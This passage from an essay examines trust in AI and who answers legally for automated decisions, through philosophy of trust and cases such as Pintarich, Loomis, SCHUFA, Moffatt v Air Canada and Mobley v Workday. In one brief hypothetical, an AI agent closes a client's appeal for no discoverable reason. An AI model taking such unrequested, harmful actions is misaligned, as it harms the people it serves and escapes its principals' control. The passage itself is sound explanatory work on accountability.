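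Step 4 also has problems. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and described its emotional reactions as programmed in advance. Nobody writes a current language model's replies in advance, and whether such models feel anything is disputed. Ryan also gives too little support for the claim that AI can't be responsible, mainly arguing that a carmaker shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for a crash by pointing to the car's autonomy. That is a good reason to hold the carmaker responsible, but it doesn't prove that the car couldn't be responsible too. Ullmann (2023), in *Causes and Reasons*, makes a related complaint that people who argue AI can't be social because it isn't human are assuming what they set out to prove. Ullmann would put AI in a new category between subjects and objects, though this leaves open what something in that category could owe anyone.

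Hawley's account allows a better argument, which doesn't depend on what machines feel. Suppose Ruth's agent writes, "I will file the appeal by Friday." To trust it in Hawley's sense, Ruth would have to believe that the agent has a commitment to file it by then. But an agent's promise doesn't bind the model that replaces it, so the only parties anyone can hold to the deadline are Ruth, who took Ana's case, and perhaps the vendor, who sold the agent as able to file appeals. Ruth can therefore rely on her agent but can't trust it as long as people run agents this way.

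### Trusting a rope

C. Thi Nguyen thinks philosophers have missed a kind of trust that has nothing to do with commitments. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a climber who trusts a rope and so stops wondering whether it will hold. Someone out for a walk usually trusts the ground in the same way, and thinks about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, the walker still has to rely on the ground but tests it before each step. Trusting something in this sense means being generally disposed, to a greater or lesser degree, not to question it.

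Nguyen compares feeling betrayed by a rope to feeling betrayed by one's own memory or trembling hands. When people stop questioning something, they build it into their own thinking and acting, so its failure shocks them as the failure of a part of themselves would. He isn't blaming the rope, and he accepts that trust between people often involves more than this. His view is therefore compatible with most of what Hawley and Baier say, but it conflicts with Ryan's claim that all trust in AI is just reliance.

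Nguyen's account fits the caseworker who clicks "confirm" very well. The caseworker may have no opinion about the system's good will, or even its accuracy, and has simply stopped asking. Unlike a climber who stops questioning a rope, the caseworker puts someone else at risk, since Ana's rent depends on the result. Nguyen thinks people with limited time and attention have to leave many things unquestioned, and an office with eighty files a day certainly does. But someone still has to decide which results the staff may leave unquestioned, and Ana can reasonably ask who decided that hers was one of them.

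### The people behind the machine

Perhaps people who say they trust a machine really trust whoever made it. Sanford Goldberg, whom Nguyen discusses, thinks people can have morally loaded expectations of a designed object because they are willing to hold its designers to account. On this view, someone who feels betrayed by a phone is really angry with the company. Similarly, Ryan says eBay users rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest products, but trust the company and the people who work there to deal with them fairly.

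Nguyen gives two replies. The first is that some systems have outgrown their makers' ability to understand or control them. The second is that a climber with an old rope wants to know whether it is still safe after years of use, which has little to do with the manufacturer's intentions. The second reply works for ropes, which the manufacturer can't alter after selling them, but less well for Ana's housing system, because the vendor can change its model at any time. Anyone who keeps relying on the model is also relying on what the vendor decides to do next.

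It is not obvious that a company or a city can be trusted either. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, tentatively argues that we don't need to distinguish trustworthiness from reliability for groups. She compares a group's public statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the machine's designers, operators and maintainers responsible for the reading's accuracy without thinking that any of them personally vouches for the reading. We can do so even without knowing who they are, just as someone can resent whoever wrote graffiti on their front door. Individuals owe us reliability only in some matters, and we need the word "trustworthy" to pick those out. But we can require public institutions to be reliable in whatever matters to us.

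Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, answers that an account based on commitment lets us trust groups as well as rely on them. If the city promised Ana in writing to recheck every refusal involving a lump sum, we would naturally say that she trusted the city to do it, and that it had let her down if it didn't. Hawley could reply that Ana loses little by giving up the word "trust", as long as the city gets its decisions right and she can hold particular people responsible when it doesn't.

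The label "trustworthy AI" can make those people harder to see. Lewis and colleagues describe it as "a proxy for trustworthy developers and engineers", and complain that companies advertise their AI as trustworthy but also say it is beyond their control once they have sold it. They discuss a call-centre company that proposed to watch its home workers through their webcams with an "artificial intelligence system". The system would have done fairly simple pattern recognition and rule checking, but calling it AI made it sound more insightful and seem separate from the managers who wanted to use it.

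Their other example is the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, after the pandemic stopped their exams. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Lewis and colleagues reply that it almost certainly did what people had told it to do. They also write that the people who brought this about remain in their positions, which is only partly right. The education secretary was still in office when they wrote, but the head of England's exams regulator had resigned within weeks, and the most senior civil servant in the education department had lost his post.

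Lewis and colleagues disagree with Ryan about trust itself. They also criticise Joanna Bryson, who wrote in 2018 that no one should trust AI because trust exists only between peers. They point out that a blind person trusts a guide dog that has never promised anything, and they expect people to go on trusting machines whatever academics tell them. Yet all of these writers think that the people who build and deploy AI must answer for it, so we can accept that conclusion without first settling what trust is.

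### Does accountability produce trust or replace it?

O'Neill thinks the common aim of rebuilding trust is mistaken, because people should trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. Deceivers often win trust they don't deserve, and honest people may fail to win any. A campaign that made the public more trusting of all AI systems would do harm wherever the systems were bad. The Ombudsman's 2017 report had a similar effect when it gave people a reason to trust Robodebt.

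If people could hold an AI system's owners to account, they might not need to trust them. Baier's customers can buy food safely without trusting everyone in the shop, because they rely on the guards. A claimant with a quick and cheap right of appeal doesn't need to trust the caseworker. This is an advantage, especially for people whom officials have treated badly and who have good reason not to trust them. But it makes the officials more like Potter's sexist employer, who behaves well only because he fears the consequences of not doing so.

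In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill discussed what happens when institutions go too far in this direction. British governments had imposed targets, league tables and detailed reporting on schools, hospitals and the police. She argued that this pulled professionals away from their real work towards whatever auditors could measure, and showed little sign of restoring trust. A housing department that has to report its AI system's error rate could lower the rate by testing the system mostly on people with regular wages, which would not help Ana.

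In any case, audits can't completely replace trust. If Ana doubts the system, the city can show her an auditor's certificate. If she doubts the auditor, it can show her that a regulator has approved them. O'Neill argues that a chain of guarantees, however long, is useless unless it ends with someone people have reason to trust.

She still wants accountability, but of a kind she calls intelligent, in which independent people who understand the work judge it and report on it in terms that others can assess. In a 2013 talk she gave the example of the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without asking questions. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her. A city could do something similar by paying a disputed benefit while it rechecks its refusal, or by naming an official who will explain the refusal. Either would be a burden on the city if its decisions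 were often wrong, so a claimant could treat the offer as evidence that the city expects its decisions to be right.

Accountability can therefore either produce trust or make it less necessary. Sanctions make it safer to rely on people whatever their motives. Having to give reasons lets others see how people treat their commitments. Ana may learn more about the department head from one honest answer about why the city bought the system than from a year of published error rates. On Hawley's account, accountability and trust are even more closely connected, because someone who says "I'm committed to this, but nobody may ask me about it" has hardly made a commitment, so there is nothing to trust them to do.

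### What surveys of trust measure

In 2025 Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne published *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* with the accounting firm KPMG. Their survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, though 66% used AI regularly. Willingness to trust AI was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%).

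The survey treats trust as a willingness to rely on what an AI system produces and to share information with it. The philosophers would call this reliance, since someone could be willing to do both without thinking the system owed them anything. This makes the gap between use and "trust" less surprising, because people can use a chatbot for recipes or first drafts, where they can easily spot a mistake, without being willing to depend on it for anything important.

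Employees' behavior looks more like trust in Nguyen's sense. About two thirds of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and more than half had made mistakes because of AI. Some people evidently stop questioning a system they wouldn't say they trust, perhaps because they are in a hurry.

In a 2025 survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, the Pew Research Center asked instead how much people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% across the countries trusted their own country to do so, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Governments can make commitments, so this question could measure trust in Hawley's sense. But some respondents may only have been predicting which governments would be competent, and a person who expects China to regulate AI effectively may not think that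 it owes them anything. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask people how they would feel if the regulation failed, and whom they would expect to explain the failure to them.

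## In law, who has made an automated decision?

The law may require an explanation of a decision from someone other than the person people expect to give it. Before a tribunal can hear Ana's appeal, it has to know whose decision the refusal was. Legal systems mostly settle this by rule, not by asking who thought about her claim, just as a contract can bind a company whose directors have never read it. *AI-Based Decisions and Disappearance of Law* (Razmetaeva and Satokhina, 2022) cites a British rule of this kind from 1988, under which the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements for creating it, even if that person wrote none of it.

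### Ministers, officials and computers

During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a factory from a food company called Carltona. An official had signed the requisition letter, and the company objected that the minister in charge had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection in 1943. Lord Greene explained that ministers have too many powers to exercise them all personally, so a decision made by an official under a minister's authority counts as the minister's. The minister must answer to Parliament for that decision, and also for the choice of official if an important matter went to somebody too junior.

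This Carltona principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the former leader of Sinn Féin, for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order to detain him, but the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider each order personally.

The principle attributes to a minister a judgment that someone else made. When a computer refuses a claim without human help, there is no such judgment, so it is doubtful that the principle covers computers. Legislatures have therefore passed special rules. LSJ's *Computer says no* recounts that the Australian parliament added section 495A to the Migration Act in 2001. According to the Department of Immigration and Citizenship's *Question taken on notice* (2012), the section lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control,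 to make any decision that the minister could make under the relevant migration law. The minister "is taken to have made" the program's decisions. Lawyers call this a deeming clause, because the law treats something as true whether or not it is. The Koala News's *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system* reports the department's statement that, in practice, computers help to grant visas but a human officer makes every refusal.

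In *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of Australian legislation that authorise automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts these laws, explains in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that administrative law requires a natural person, identified by position or title, to be ultimately responsible for each decision. But its list of usual choices includes an agency with its own legal personality, so an institution can hold that responsibility instead of a natural person.

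Section 2 of Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* allows an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make a benefit decision for the Secretary of State. For some decisions, the responsible person can work for a contractor. The section doesn't expressly deem the minister to have decided, but the effect is probably much the same, because the decision was the minister's to make. The officer responsible for running the computer may know nothing about any particular claim.

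### A letter that decided nothing

Without a rule of this kind, an official letter may not contain a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an officer spoke to him and then typed some details into a template, which a computer system used to produce and send a letter. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

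The officer had not read the letter before it went out. He testified that he had not decided anything about the interest, because he wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve any cancellation above A$75,000.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that here there was only the expression. They accepted that people might see the result as unfair, but thought such cases were unlikely to arise very often.

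Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that an official who dictated a letter and signed it without checking it could not disown it afterwards, and that typing into a template is no different. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He also thought the majority's idea of a decision was becoming outdated, because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and people became involved only when somebody asked for a review.

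The judges disagreed about how to interpret an earlier case about a beach polo tournament. A shire council had given one organiser a permit, and a court held that by doing so it had refused a rival who wanted the same beach on the same day, although nobody had thought about refusing. Kerr took this to show that officials can make a decision without thinking about it. The majority replied that the polo case concerned a different issue, whether the rival could ask for a review.

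Their reply matters to someone like Ana, who might have nothing to appeal against if a refusal that nobody considered were not a decision. The majority left room to avoid this result by accepting that their description of a decision might not fit every issue. But Ana might have to show that it didn't fit her case before she could argue about her back pay. Kerr's test seems better for people who receive official letters, since they can tell what a letter means but not what its sender was thinking. The High Court refused leave to appeal in October 2018, so the majority's ruling stood (The Tax Institute, 2018).

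Australia has dealt with the wider problem one statute at a time. In 2023, the inquiry into Robodebt recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had asked the Attorney-General to develop one. The framework still didn't exist on 7 September, when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

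Parliament had meanwhile passed a law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, examined the bill as the government introduced it. That version would let computer programs take actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming "a state of mind". Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a more modest purpose, using computers for administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. It adds that the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start.

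The phrase about a state of mind would help with the problem in *Pintarich*, whether or not its drafters intended that. The tax office could cancel his interest only if it was "satisfied" of certain things, and nobody there had been satisfied of them.

### What does deeming achieve if nobody considered the case?

Suppose Ana's country has a clause like section 495A for housing benefit, which treats the head of the housing department as having made every decision the AI system produces. The refusal is then certainly a decision. The time limit for an appeal can run from its date, and Ana knows whose decision she is challenging. The department head can't tell the tribunal that the computer refused Ana, or disown the letter because nobody meant to send it.

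These advantages depend on the rest of the law. The clause identifies a decision-maker but doesn't give Ana a right of appeal, and a legislature can undo the clause's benefits in another section. iTnews reported Edward Santow's warning that the disability insurance bill would make automated decisions harder to review. Claimants also need to know that a computer was involved. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so.

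The clause also does not give a reason for the refusal. Under the Carltona principle, a minister who has never seen the file can ask the official who dealt with it. A deeming clause still attributes the decision to the minister, but no official has dealt with the file. If Ana asks the department head why back pay counted as monthly income, the head has to ask the vendor, and may learn how the system reached its result without finding anyone who thought the result was right. Unlike the infant king, the department head is able to answer, but nobody made the judgment Ana is asking about.

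It may also be unclear whether the clause covers anything beyond the decision itself. Officials often have a legal duty to consider a claimant's circumstances, and a court can set a decision aside if they didn't. Ana could argue that the department head is taken to have decided her claim but not to have considered it. The city could reply that running the program counts as considering it. A clause that mentions only decisions arguably leaves both arguments open. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies to take legal advice before they automate decisions that call for judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. It warns that parliamentary committees will check whether a system would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual attention.

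The mistake could also be difficult to correct. The Migration Act allows the minister to replace a program's decision with a more favourable one if the program was not functioning correctly. The system misread Ana's back pay because of what it had learned in training, so the city could say that it was functioning as the vendor had built it. If her country had copied this rule too, the department head might need another legal power to correct the refusal.

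Razmetaeva and Satokhina, following the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, divide responsibility into attributing an act to its doer, retribution for the act, and compensation for the harm. They fear that AI will leave only compensation. Deeming clauses restore a limited form of attribution, since they attribute the refusal to an office whose holder did not refuse anyone. This form of attribution is closer to what Arendt called political responsibility than to guilt.

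### A judge and a secret score

In a criminal court, the judge clearly passes the sentence, but it is harder to say what the judge may rely on. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The scores were high, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed the information about him, because its maker treated this as a trade secret.

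In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also include a warning to judges about the scores' limits, including that the method is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals. When Loomis challenged his sentence, the judge who had imposed it said it would have been the same without the scores.

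On this approach, the sentence remains the judge's own as long as the judge has independent reasons for it. An appeal court can check whether those reasons support the sentence, but not whether the judge would have found them as convincing without seeing a high score. The judge may not know either. In Johansson and Hall's experiment, people sincerely defended a photograph they had not chosen. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

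### When producing a score counts as deciding

The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

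Two companies might escape this rule by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to meet their payments. A person who had been turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA about their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to customers such as banks, which made the decisions. If this was right, SCHUFA owed no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

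The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The court in *Pintarich* found no decision because nobody had reached a conclusion, while the court in *SCHUFA* found one even though nobody at the agency had considered the applicant. The courts were applying different laws. The Australian judges asked whether an official had used a statutory power, and the European judges asked who should have duties towards a person affected by a calculation. It makes sense to answer the European question by looking at the effect of an output rather than at anyone's state of mind. But the European court did not define how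 strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. A bank that overrides one low score in ten might reasonably argue that it makes its own decisions.

If Ana lives in the EU, Article 22 may still cover the refusal of her claim even though a caseworker clicked to confirm it. If caseworkers confirm nearly every refusal the system proposes, the city draws strongly on the system's output, and that output may count as the decision. In that case, the city would need a law that authorises automated decisions on housing benefit and contains safeguards for claimants, because there is no contract to rely on and people who need help with their rent can hardly give free consent. Without such a law, the refusal would be unlawful even if the system had calculated Ana's income correctly.

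Ana may also be able to turn to the vendor, depending on its role. SCHUFA scored people for its own business, which made it a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process personal data. A vendor that runs software on the city's instructions is normally only a "processor", so the city has to answer to Ana. But if the vendor had scored Ana from its own database and sold the result to the city, she could demand an explanation from the vendor directly.

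### What explanation does European law require?

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The preamble mentions one, but Article 22 does not, and Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that no such right exists. But Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the answer depended largely on what this phrase meant.

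The EU Court of Justice interpreted the right to an explanation of automated decisions in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to show how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

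Ana's city could meet this standard with two sentences: "The system counted your lump sum as monthly income. If our records had shown it as overdue wages, the system would have approved your claim." She could take that to the tribunal. Coeckelbergh also recommends this kind of explanation. It would expose the mistake without giving anyone's reason for it. The court requires an account of what the system did with her data, which can exist even if no official had a reason.

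The right in Article 15 is clearest for decisions that fall under Article 22, so an organisation could try to avoid it by involving a human. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 partly addresses this. It lets people ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system what part the system played in a significant decision about them, and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a person made the final choice. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the act's rules for high-risk systems, and to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

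The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in early 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so it should still count if a caseworker clicks "confirm" without reading the file. In Britain, Ana could no longer argue that automation was forbidden unless a special law allowed it, but she could still insist that someone look at her payslips. The EU court decided *SCHUFA* after Brexit, so British courts don't have to follow it, and it is uncertain whether they would treat a score as a decision.

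### Who holds the evidence?

A right to an explanation is of little use if the organisation that owes it can't explain the decision. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot thinks that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence it needs. One company may supply the model, another the data and a third the software that connects them. Businesses often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but they are less likely to record which version of the model they used, what instructions and documents it received, or which score threshold led to a refusal. Suppliers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

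Ana's city has a copy of its letter, a score of 0.31 and a record of the caseworker's click. Only the vendor can say which payments the model treated as income, and only if it kept that information. Suppose the tribunal hears her appeal eight months later, after the vendor has replaced the model twice. The city could run her file through the current version, which might approve her. That would be some reason to pay her, but it would not explain why the old version refused her or show which other families it had refused by the same mistake. The city could find out only if, before signing the contract, it had required the vendor to keep every version of the model and a full record of each result.

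## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

Even if Ana wins her appeal, the tribunal may be able to award only the benefit she was owed. If she borrowed at a high rate while she waited, she would probably have to sue somebody to recover the interest. A court would then have to decide who must bear the loss, which is a different question from whose decision the refusal was. The same question arises between private parties when a chatbot misinforms a customer or an AI agent spends money badly. Courts mostly answer it with law that is much older than computers.

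### Two chatbots

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved families. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but the reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months asking for a refund. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

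In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission", though Air Canada may never have put it so boldly. Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline's argument would have been no better if Moffatt had been talking to a person, since companies normally answer for what their staff tell customers.

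Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

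Steve Hedley called this "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, in an email exchange among law professors (Daly, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). It came from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline cited contract terms without producing them and did not say what kind of chatbot it was using. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care, although nobody had presented evidence of how it tested the chatbot. In practice this comes close to making a company pay for any wrong answer that a customer reasonably believes. A better-prepared company might show that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly or had put a clear warning above the chat window.

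New York City was similarly embarrassed by MyCity, a chatbot that advised people on running a business. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, lists some of its advice, which nobody at City Hall had written: employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and fire people for reporting sexual harassment.

If a café owner believed the chatbot and took the waiters' tips, the waiters could claim their money from the owner, who couldn't plead ignorance of the law. Recovering that loss from the city would be harder for the owner than suing an airline. The owner bought nothing from the city, and New York's courts generally require people who sue a city over its public functions to show that it owed them a special duty, beyond its duty to the public. The owner could easily lose, although Farrar describes government agencies as legally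 responsible for compensating anyone their chatbots harm, which may be how the law ought to work.

### Carelessness

Negligence is the most general of these rules. The person who sues has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. It can apply to anyone involved, such as a developer who skipped obvious tests, a business that let an agent use its bank account without a spending limit, or a user who ignored a warning.

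Negligence law is harder to apply when an agent chooses its own steps. *Acting with AI* (2026) asks whether the one acting in such cases is the human who gave the instruction, the developer who determined what the agent could do, or the system that selected how to do it. If the user didn't choose the harmful step and the developer couldn't have foreseen it, a court may find that neither was careless. Ruth and her vendor are in roughly this position after the agent closed Ana's appeal for no discoverable reason.

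*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules. Courts have long experience with people who cause harm through things they only partly control, such as horses and new drugs, but they have no settled idea of reasonable care for AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct considered reasonable today may look negligent once the industry has firmer standards.

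Courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when a stranger has lost only money. A pedestrian with a broken leg has a much easier claim than someone whose investment went wrong. This difficulty did not arise in Moffatt because the airline had misinformed its own customer.

### Employees and agents

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. But the employee must have committed a legal wrong. If Ana's caseworker carelessly confirmed a mistaken result, and the law allowed her to sue for that kind of carelessness, the city could be liable. If the system refused her claim without a caseworker, no employee would have been careless in handling it, and software has no legal duties to breach. Ana would then have to show that the city itself was negligent, for example in choosing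 the system. Automation can therefore remove one way of getting compensation. Courts could restore it by extending vicarious liability to cases where a human who did what the software did would have been negligent.

Agency law seems a more natural fit, since people call these systems agents. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. The principal is bound by what the agent does within the authority they have given, so an estate agent who accepts an offer with the owner's permission commits the owner. The principal is also bound if their own conduct led others to believe that the agent had authority.

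An AI system is not an agent in this sense. According to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of US common law, states that software can be neither principal nor agent. Agency is a relation between two parties who consent to it and can have obligations to each other. *AI Agents are not ready* gives three further reasons. It is unclear who an AI agent's principal is, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what it does. The AI agent also can't fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and the threat of liability doesn't deter it. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate whoever trusted them, but when software does so, there is no agent to sue.

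Legal scholars still find agency law useful. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify long-standing problems with people who act for others, such as agents who know more than their principals or serve someone else's interests. Kolt thinks the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly uses the rules for human agents to specify harms to avoid, and advises against applying those rules directly. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* is more optimistic, arguing that no one can design such a framework from scratch and that courts would do better to adapt agency law case by case.

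An important American case, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), applies agency law to a company that sells AI. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools, which employers use for hiring, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it merely supplied a tool that applied the employers' criteria. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers "delegated their traditional function of rejecting candidates" to Workday and that its software was taking part in the decisions. She also noted his allegation that he had received rejections outside business hours.

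The alleged agent of the employers is Workday itself, although PYMNTS describes it as Workday's screening tool. The law already allows a company to be an agent, so a person who has never dealt with Workday may be able to sue it even though the software is still legally a tool.

Nobody has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let the company appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can sue under the federal age discrimination law over practices that disproportionately affect older people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says that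 two different companies built the three disputed features, which each customer configures for itself. The problem of many hands becomes a procedural argument here, because the more people who shaped the results, the harder it is for applicants to sue together. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, thousands of applicants will have to decide whether to sue alone.

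### Defective products

Product liability makes the manufacturer pay when a defective product causes harm. The injured person must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but in principle doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. In practice, when the defect is in the design, American courts often ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which comes close to asking whether the maker was negligent.

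In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla must pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, and business groups have submitted a brief asking the appeal court to overturn the verdict (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*).

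*Benavides* shows that a jury can find both the human and the manufacturer at fault. McGee was obviously careless, but that did not excuse a company whose product, the jury thought, was also defective. The case is less helpful for harm that comes from text or from a purchase. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that product liability developed around physical goods, while AI agents are software. It is also unclear what counts as a defect in a language model whose answers are usually good. A single false answer might be enough, or the claimant might have to show that the model gives too many of them.

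The EU has settled part of this question with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, the directive explicitly classifies AI and software as "products". The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so a claim might succeed against the developer of the model inside somebody else's application. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

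Under the directive, a maker is not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has chosen otherwise. This makes foreseeability relevant again. The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have used it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans who lose money or suffer discrimination because of an AI system therefore still depend largely on national rules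 about fault, though data protection law may help them find out what happened.

### Can a company blame the machine?

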